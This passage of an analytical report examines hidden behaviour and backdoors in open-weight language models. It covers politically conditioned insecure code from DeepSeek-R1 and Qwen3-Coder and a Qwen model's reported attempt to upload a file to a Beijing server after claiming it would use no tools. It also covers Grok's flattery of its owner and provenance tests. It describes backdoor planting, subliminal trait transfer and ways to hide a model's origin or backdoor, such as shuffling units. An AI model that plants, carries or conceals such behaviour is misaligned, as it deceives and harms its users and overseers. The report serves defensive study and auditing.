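Kaneko's own theorem favours the defender, but it covers only attackers who plant a backdoor through the labels on poisoned training examples, which mark whether the model should misbehave. To install a trigger rule this way, the training process must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same process and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

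Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this. Kaneko first used a rule that depended on one number at a secret position in a list of 16. The attacker's model applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction achieved 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret cryptographic key, neither the attacker's model nor the defender's reconstruction did better than guessing.

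The defender in these experiments already had examples of the trigger, which someone examining a suspect model usually lacks. For simple triggers made of a few fixed strings, Kaneko obtained usable examples with an existing search tool, but the search required knowing which output the attacker wanted. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the random numbers used in training or writes the weights directly. A hostile developer that trains the original model can do either, while someone who only puts poisoned pages on the internet can't.

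## DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder: politically conditioned code and attempts to retrain it

Someone testing a foreign company's model can't check the results against a known answer, as researchers can with their own test models. But they can change a detail of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the client's name, and see whether the model's work changes. Three companies have tried this on Chinese coding models. All three found that the models wrote less secure code for some clients that Beijing might regard as opponents, but none has shown that a developer intended this.

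### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the largest test. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Most versions named a client, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The researchers sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then scored the security of each program from 1 to 5.

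With no client named, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. When the programs were for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Out of 100 programs for the Tibetan client, about eight had a flaw that could be attributed to the client's description, and 19 would have had one anyway.

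The 27.2% is the only rate CrowdStrike gives for a named client, and it comes from at most 250 responses. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking and assumed that other sensitive clients produced smaller effects. A rough calculation supports him. If the client made no difference and the true rate was 19% throughout, the highest rate among 120 versions would still reach about 25% by chance, and there would be roughly a one in ten chance of at least one reaching 27.2%.

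So the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike's broader finding, that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, is stronger. In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a Uyghur community website in a prompt with several sensitive terms. R1 built a working site but left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the versions protected passwords badly or not at all. The flaws in a football fan site were milder.

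The AI judge is another possible source of error. On 85 responses that a human also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If its mistakes had nothing to do with the client, they would make the gap look smaller than it was. They could create a false gap only if words like "Tibet" affected the judge too.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same pattern as R1, often in a more extreme form. The American model had apparently picked up the bias from the Chinese model's output, which should worry anyone who trains models on such output.

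### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which then made its code less secure. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, the effect seen when models fine-tuned on insecure code began endorsing violence, though here political training would have affected code. CrowdStrike didn't test this hypothesis.

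The law's scope is less clear than this explanation implies. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that the rules exempt work that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, and found no provision specifically about publishing model weights. But a developer that offers the same model to Chinese customers still has to comply.

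A conflict between helping and refusing might also produce bad code. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. In a later test by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, another Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, quoted a rule against military work and then did the work anyway. Its code relied on six software packages that did not exist. This is a single example, but it shows how a partly suppressed refusal could look like sabotage.

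The type of flaw also makes deliberate sabotage less likely. Any criminal who finds a missing login check can exploit it, so it doesn't give Beijing exclusive access. A saboteur who cared most about deniability might still choose small increases in ordinary flaws, and CrowdStrike's data can't rule that out. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, went further than his company's paper when he told Cyber Daily that users of such a model had "a Loyal Language Model". The tests showed that the model wrote worse code for certain clients, but not that it was disposed to advance anyone's interests.

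### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes a May 2026 test of four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When told it was working for a US government agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse for vulnerabilities. Two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% worse, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's improved by 18%.

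According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, mainly because the models refused so often. That averages seven or eight scored programs for each combination of the five models and 27 client descriptions, although the company repeated some important tests up to 15 times. It gives no margins of error, and a 5% difference could easily be chance. Refusals can also distort the comparison between clients, because if a model refuses different tasks for different clients, the scored programs come from different sets of tasks.

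The company used tasks involving Russia as a control. If a model refused to help an American agency investigate China but would help it investigate Russia, the refusal was presumably due to the subject rather than the agency. This design is sensible for studying refusals but provides little evidence about code quality. The appendix states that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its chart shows no average refusal rate above 80%.

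Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a large government contractor and promotes its own tools for testing foreign models.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

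Hirundo has a more direct interest, because it sells retraining that removes unwanted behaviour from models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The company changed only the phrase identifying who the service was for.

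Hirundo's measurements are better than those in the earlier tests. It ran each finished service and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than relying on an AI judge's opinion of the code. It built 190 services each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral prompts, half of which named no client and half of which named a football fan club.

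The attacks broke into 70% of the services for the American contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% is the relative difference between these rates, and the absolute difference is 11 percentage points. Adding an instruction to write secure code did not close the gap between the American contractor and neutral clients, but this part of the test included only 70 services for the contractor and 140 for neutral clients.

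| Comparison | Vulnerable or exploitable | Gap in percentage points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: Tibetan control system against no client | 27.2% and 19% | 8.2 | 1 to 16 |
| Qwen3-Coder: US against Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 11 | 1 to 21 |
| Qwen3-Coder, asked for secure code: US contractor against neutral | 74% and 59% | 15 | 2 to 28 |

The ranges are simple estimates from the sample sizes, and the first assumes 250 responses on each side. All three narrowly exclude zero, so the true gaps could be anywhere from near zero to about twice as large as reported.

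Hirundo measured a different flaw for the Hong Kong group. Any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets in nearly half of the group's services, compared with about a third of the neutral clients' services. Hirundo puts the relative increase at 28%.

The Chinese contractor is a useful control because it separates the effect of the country from the effect of working in defence. But the headline results use different controls. Hirundo compares the American contractor with the Chinese one in one result and with neutral clients in another, and it compares the Hong Kong group with neutral clients on leaks. Four kinds of client allow six pairings on each of two measures. If the client made no difference, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one "significant" result about 46% of the time. Three would be much less likely, so chance does not explain the whole pattern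 very well.

How far the pattern extends is less clear. According to anoni.net, Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a sample of eleven. The company acknowledges that it picked the American and Hong Kong clients as edge cases, and that the study can't establish whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Luria nevertheless describes the work of CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

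As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team. The closest thing to a replication is Booz Allen's earlier result for Qwen3-Coder. It is in the same direction, but the sizes can't be compared, because a 130% increase would take a 59% failure rate above 100%.

For someone deciding whether to use the model, the high failure rate for every client may matter more than the gap between clients. Uren (2026) makes this point in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, noting that even the best case failed more than half the time and that users would need other safeguards. The problem extends beyond Chinese models. In OX Security tests described by The Hacker News, the popular AI app builders Lovable, Base44 and Bolt all produced an exploitable wiki even when the prompt asked for a secure one.

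### Did retraining close the gaps?

Hirundo then retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The company tested both versions on its own set of 500 political questions. According to anoni.net, 46.6% of the original model's answers counted as censored, biased or propagandistic, compared with 4.0% of the retrained model's. In the retrained model, none of the three code gaps was statistically significant. Luria concludes that the political alignment caused the vulnerability and that removing the alignment eliminated it.

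But a gap can stop being statistically significant without disappearing. With 190 services per client, Hirundo would have missed a real gap of five points about four times in five. Even a fall from 11 points to zero in the difference between the two contractors would not be statistically significant ($p \approx 0.11$), because both measurements are so uncertain. The evidence that the gaps shrank is somewhat stronger when all three are taken together.

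Selection is also a problem, because the largest differences in one set of results tend to shrink when measured again, even if nothing has changed. Hirundo could have allowed for this by testing a third model given the same amount of unrelated retraining, but it compared only the original and retrained versions.

anoni.net reports that another comparison in the study's appendix still showed a significant difference between the American contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now responds to the type of organisation instead of the country. That may be right, but the American contractor's services would still be worse than a football club's.

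CrowdStrike's tests had already indicated that the behaviour is in the weights, which Luria claims to have been the first to show. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded model without outside filters, so any consistent difference between prompts had to come from the weights. Evidence linking the insecure code to the political training would be new, but the only such evidence is Hirundo's own before-and-after test.

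### Earlier and later attempts to remove political bias

Perplexity, an American AI search company, had already tried to remove censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by retraining it, and published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. Its experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. People and AI judges then checked the model's answers to more than 1,000 test questions. Perplexity reported that retraining had not weakened the model's mathematics or reasoning.

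Later that year, Can Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight version. It resisted censorship at full precision, but a quantised copy again refused to answer in line with the Party's positions. Quantising stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and it usually changes behaviour little. A defender who retrains a model and then quantises it should therefore test the quantised copy.

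Perplexity checked R1 1776's answers to questions. CrowdStrike's study of code, published nine months later, gave results for R1 and the smaller Llama-based version, but not for R1 1776. It is unclear whether the retraining also made R1's code safer for a Tibetan client, though it might have done so unintentionally if CrowdStrike's explanation is right.

In more recent attempts to remove bias, developers have also tested for the bias they targeted. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026. According to anoni.net, an AI judge found censorship in 98 of 113 answers on sensitive subjects before the edit and in 4 afterwards, but Interpretic hasn't published its method or named the judge.

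Hirundo has also patched 17 "decision models", small models that decide what a larger AI system may answer or do. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) found that many popular ones, built on Qwen, were more inclined to restrict a request simply because it concerned China. Perplexity's model rated such requests 16 points higher out of 100 than similar requests about other places. Perplexity had removed censorship from R1, but was now shipping a model that inherited some from Qwen. The patches reduced the bias by 46% to 82%. Google's own decision model showed a bias of 5.1 points, which may be a more realistic target than zero.

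### What official evaluations measured

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Its censorship tests are the most relevant to hidden behaviour because they show how much a result can depend on the language of the test. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of this bias. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese.

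Language only partly explains why models refuse political questions. In a study of 145 such questions, summarised by anoni.net, every model, including those from outside China, refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in autumn 2025, also measured hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Although this is an ordinary weakness rather than a planted one, an adversary who can hijack an agent through a web page may not need a backdoor in its weights.

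These evaluations had a political purpose as well as a technical one. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates". The political purpose doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it is a reason to rely on them more than on the commentary.

Other official work has concentrated on what Chinese models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested, among other things, whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A government needs to know this, but a company can't use the result to determine whether Kimi K3 will write worse code for it than for somebody else.

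### Grok and Elon Musk

A model can favour a particular party even if no adversary trained it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions, behaviour that would have been alarming in a model from a hostile state.

xAI's explanation was mundane. When someone asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, remembered that xAI had made it, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI dealt with this by changing the system prompt. That was a reasonable repair for a service it controlled, but it left the weights alone, and a company running downloaded weights writes its own system prompt.

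In November 2025 Grok was producing claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren cited this alongside the DeepSeek findings as another unexpected result of imposing an ideology on a model. He didn't show that anyone trained Grok to flatter Musk, and the two incidents may have had different causes. But Grok's developer said that nobody planned its bias towards its owner, so if an auditor finds that a Chinese model favours Beijing, that bias may also be unplanned.

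### Removing one bias and missing another

If a larger study confirmed that removing political censorship from Qwen3-Coder also made its code equally secure for every client, that would be evidence against deliberate sabotage. Undoing the political training should reduce security flaws that were a side effect of it. But someone who trained the model to write flawed code for American contractors would have no need to tie that behavior to its answers about Tiananmen Square.

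For the same reason, the result would offer little reassurance about anything else in the weights. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another only when both removals changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same way. A backdoor triggered by the naming habits in federal contractors' software, like the one Banerjee and Aarne imagined, might share nothing with political censorship. In that case, the retrained model would pass Hirundo's 500 questions and still contain the backdoor.

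Testing each client separately takes a lot of data when the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of DeepSeek's, a tester needs about 410 responses per client. A list of 1,000 clients would take more than 400,000 responses, and the tester would have to collect them again after retraining. That is feasible for short programs, but it covers only the clients on the list.

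Comparing averages is also a poor way to find rare behavior. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview model from Alibaba, had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the upload. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt worked normally when Cohere reran it.

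Cohere competes with Alibaba, which was not immediately available for comment when AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) appeared. A plausible innocent explanation is that Alibaba trained the model to use tools on its own cloud servers and the model repeated a command it had learned there. A company that retrained the model to stop this would struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. If the original rate was one in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 calls without an upload to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

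## Establishing which model a set of weights came from

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model had started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it, and one request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Cursor quickly blocked this kind of inspection. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, nevertheless confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said not mentioning Kimi had been a mistake.

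In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot welcomed Cursor's use of Kimi, saying that Kimi provided "the foundation" and that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement. Cursor has since been open about the model's origin. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the base, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor chose it after testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how efficiently they ran.

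A label revealed where Composer 2 came from, and both companies then confirmed it. Nobody worked it out by examining the model. If Cursor had renamed the model first, its customers might still not know. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee later got documents and briefings from Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, but a customer can't demand those.

Robinson said that Kimi accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. The origin may still matter, because Zhan and colleagues found that a planted backdoor could partly survive a simplified version of Cursor's retraining. There is no sign that Moonshot planted anything in Kimi K2.5, but if someone found a backdoor in it, every company using a model derived from it would need to know.

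### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is a short string calculated from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a different string, so a user who knows the correct checksum can tell whether anyone has altered the file.

Harmful alterations can be tiny. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 in less than six minutes by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next fragment of text always matched the original's, but a checksum would have exposed the change immediately.

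The user has to get the correct checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, since anyone who uploads a tampered model can publish a matching checksum beside it. Digital signatures deal with this. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file is exactly what the holder of the secret key signed.

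If the adversary holds the key, the signature shows only that the defender has the adversary's own weights, including anything planted in them. That still rules out tampering by someone else along the way, and it gives the defender an authentic original to use as a reference model when examining later versions.

Signatures can't show that one model was retrained from another, though. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 have different checksums, as two unrelated models would. Tracing a model through retraining requires a feature of the weights that retraining changes only slowly.

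### Testing weights for common descent

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) identifies such a feature in the order of a model's internal units. The random numbers a model starts from determine this order, which doesn't affect the output, and ordinary training doesn't change it. If two models share a starting point, unit 17 in a layer of one should therefore resemble unit 17 in the same layer of the other. Otherwise, it should resemble that unit no more than any other in the layer.

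To test this, the researchers measure the similarity of the two models, $s_0$. They then shuffle the units of one model $T$ times and measure the similarity after each shuffle, which gives $s_1$ to $s_T$. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just one more random order, and its similarity is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. The chance of a result at least this extreme is essentially

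$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t : s_t\ge s_0\}}{T+1}$$

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible value of $p$ is 1%. A faster version of the test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matches follow the original order. Combining the results from all the layers can give values of $p$ too small for a computer to store.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. It also gave no false alarm on two models the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts. The guarantee on the false alarm rate requires only that the tester's own model was trained in the ordinary way, so it holds even if the supplier of the suspect model can't be trusted.

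One of the related models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion fragments of text, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, and the test still detected its descent with near certainty. That doesn't show that the test would work on Composer 2, which is a more extreme case. Robinson estimates that Cursor used about three times as much computing on it as Moonshot had used on Kimi. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, though, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate attempts rather than to change weights.

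Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its units after retraining, which is also one way to hide a backdoor from a comparison of weights. Zhu and colleagues devised a test that still works after shuffling. In many language models, each layer contains two sets of weights whose units must be in the same order, or the output changes. The test uses each set separately to match the two models' units, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree if one model came from the other.

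This test lacks the exact guarantee of the first, but it correctly separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also still worked when the researchers replaced the units in any one of a model's 32 layers with newly trained ones. But an adversary could replace many layers at once, or find a transformation that nobody has thought of. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every possibility.

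Companies have begun to turn these ideas into tools. In April 2026 the American networking company Cisco released a free program that combines five measurements of models' weights to test whether two models share an origin. It was wrong on 4 of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. It can also compare a suspect model with a database of about 150 base models, but it can't identify the true ancestor if that model isn't in the database, perhaps because the adversary never released it.

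### Testing outputs when the weights are secret

Cursor's customers don't have Composer 2's weights, so they can test only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this. The tester sends the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and counts how often their answers start with the same fragment of text.

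Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also measures the suspect's agreement with several unrelated control models. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if it agrees with that parent more often than with every control, by a statistically significant margin. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 45, so the suspect probably descends from that parent.

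Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. When the method identified one model as a descendant of another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Those are good results for a method that needs only the models' answers, but Kimi K2.5 is about 250 times the size of the largest model tested. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide the relationship, and they warn that heavy retraining could erase the resemblance.

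Zhu and colleagues also tried a different comparison of outputs and found it unreliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two unrelated models did.

Newer methods address some of these problems. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for cases where the tester has many possible ancestors to consider. It repeatedly picks out candidates with unusually high similarity until none stands out. The resulting set should include every true relative among the candidates, at a confidence level the tester chooses in advance.

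*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test of a model's origin based on the order of the training data. Models tend to remember best what they saw late in training. If a suspect model remembers a developer's data better the later the developer used it, the suspect probably descends from that developer's model. The test gives exact probabilities, but it is resource-intensive. It also requires the original developer's training data, so Moonshot could use it to check whether someone had copied Kimi, but a customer who suspected that a product contained Kimi could not.

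### American models with Chinese ancestors

Like Composer 2, some of the Nemotron models from the American chip company NVIDIA have Chinese ancestry. NVIDIA built some Nemotron models from its own weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from Alibaba's Qwen, and it documents which are which. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this record to check whether the ancestry was still detectable. For each Nemotron model, it found the most similar models in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. It did this once with Cisco's program, which compares weights, and once with a method from the company VAIL, which compares behaviour.

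| Origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of most similar models, by weights | Qwen share of most similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order. The models that NVIDIA trained from its own starting point (second row) were no closer to Qwen in their weights than chance would predict, but they were somewhat closer in their behaviour. NVIDIA documents using Qwen models to generate training data, which could have made its models behave more like Qwen without giving them any of Qwen's weights. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the group has only about ten models and the similarity could have other causes, such as similar data or design.

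These are group averages, and they are weak evidence about an individual model. Even for Nemotron models built from Qwen, about three-quarters or more of the most similar models were not Qwen. Cisco describes a match as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. For a formal finding of descent, Chang and colleagues require documents that name the parent model, a check of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis.

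A rule based on the publisher's country would treat every Nemotron model as American. That might be reasonable if the rule is about who can be sued or who controls updates, but it would not keep out a backdoor inherited from Qwen.

### Proofs of training

Even a perfect test of descent would show only that a model came from Kimi, not what data Moonshot had trained Kimi on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data produced its weights. It builds on earlier work on "proof of learning", in which a developer proves that it did the training.

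The developer gives a verifier a full record of the training, including the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier chooses some of the intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for those intervals and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole training run.

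A dishonest developer might list data it never used. The verifier can test for this because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a saved copy shows no such improvement on the data supposedly used just before it was saved, the record is probably false. The developer also has to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which makes it harder to hide a backdoor in numbers that only look random, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues.

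Small additions of poisoned data are harder to catch. If the poisoned data affects one interval in 100 and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random, the verifier has a 90% chance of missing it. Even honest repetitions don't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The verifier therefore has to allow for some difference, and a few hundred poisoned documents might change the weights by less than the amount allowed.

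*PoTS* (2025), short for "proof of training steps", tries to catch backdoors earlier. An auditor follows the training and checks individual steps against the data and settings the developer declared. The check measures how the model's final layer, which turns its internal activity into probabilities for the next fragment of text, responds to small changes in the input. Checking a step is about three times faster than performing it. In experiments, these checks made attacks much less successful, even when up to 10% of the training data contained triggers.

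Neither method works without the original developer, because the final weights don't contain the order of the data or the intermediate copies, and an outsider can't reconstruct them. A hostile developer that sabotaged the model will not hand over an honest record of how it was trained.

Developers who planted no backdoor may also refuse to publish a complete training record. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and three other companies of training their models on vast numbers of answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms. If the accusation is true, a complete record would be evidence against them, so a defender can learn very little about backdoors from their refusal to publish one.

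Proofs of training are more realistic for developers that want to be trusted. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA released two Nemotron models in March 2026 along with their training data and reinforcement learning methods. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into their training. But a valid record shows only which data the developer used. Someone still has to judge whether that data is harmless, and a reviewer would probably approve the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer Michael in German.

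### How traits pass through unrelated data

A defender that doesn't trust a model can stop using it. Cursor may drop its Chinese models, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company is also training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. But the old model's answers are an obvious source of cheap training data for its replacement. Training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

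In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues published *Subliminal Learning*, which showed that a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that are not apparent in that output. They told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

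Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and they filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal models. Traits also passed through code and through written reasoning about mathematics problems.

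The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not affect a Qwen model. The one exception was that traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but those two models apparently started from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a common starting point matters. A simplified version is short. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's special training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Its weights change by

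$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's special training, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. The argument would fail for a student that started from different weights, because its $J$ would be different. The result covers only small steps, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer in practice.

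Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, later traced the effect to a small number of places in the data where teacher models with different traits would have written something different. Leaving those places out of training mostly stopped the transfer. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually had the same result.

However, an attacker can design data to be more robust. Draganov and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect for realistic training data in *Phantom Transfer*. Their attack succeeded on several models, including GPT-4.1, and still worked when another model paraphrased every example. It could also plant behaviour that appeared only in response to a password. As Clarke and colleagues found with their German-speaking model, adding clean examples can turn a trait too weak to notice into a working backdoor.

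### Training a new model on an adversary's outputs

The safest course is to avoid using an adversary's outputs at all. A defender that does use them should at least start from a model with a different origin, which Zhu and colleagues' test can check. The test detects only whether two models began from the same random initial weights, so it misses distillation. This makes it less useful for tracing every influence on a model, but it suits this purpose because subliminal learning works best between models with a common starting point.

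Many defenders will fail this check without realising it. More than 150,000 models are derived from Qwen, so a company could easily train one Qwen descendant on the answers of another, even if neither has "Qwen" in its name. The company could also be using a closed model over the internet, in which case it would have no weights to test.

Having a different origin does not protect a model from learning traits that are visible in its training data. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers is not descended from R1, but it picked up R1's bias against certain clients because it could learn the bias from the answers themselves. Filtering the data can help if the defender knows what to look for.

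Starting from a public model carries another risk. Forethought describes an attacker who gets a model's weights partway through training, makes a secretly loyal copy, and measures how the copy's weights differ from the original's. The attacker then searches for harmless-looking data that would push the original in the same direction. Forethought presents this as a research question, not as something anyone has done. Stealing half-trained weights from an AI company would be difficult, but an adversary can download the same published weights that a defender starts from. If the defender also trains on the adversary's outputs, the adversary chooses the data.

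## Where the comparison between agents and models holds and where it fails

A company running a model trained by an adversary has to do most of what MI5 did when it ran a captured spy. The table matches each of the handlers' jobs with its nearest counterpart in running a model.

| Handlers' job | Counterpart for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Vet the recruit | Audit the weights and trace their origin | Testers can repeat an audit exactly, but have no life history to check |
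| Find a hidden warning signal | Find a trigger | A trigger goes from the adversary to the model, while an agent's signal goes the other way |
| Close a concealed second channel | Screen inputs and restrict the model's tools | The model's ordinary work can carry the messages |
| Notice that the agent has been turned back | Retest after updates and monitor the model in use | Downloaded weights don't change by themselves |
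| Keep the agent willing | None, apart from retraining | A model has no known motive that money or gratitude could change |

Begoum defined control as a case officer's ability to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage. He warned that an officer does not control an agent "the way he controls an automobile". A model's owner comes much closer to that, because the owner can switch the model off and decide which tools it may use. But the owner may still not know how the model will respond to a particular input.

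### Signals and second channels

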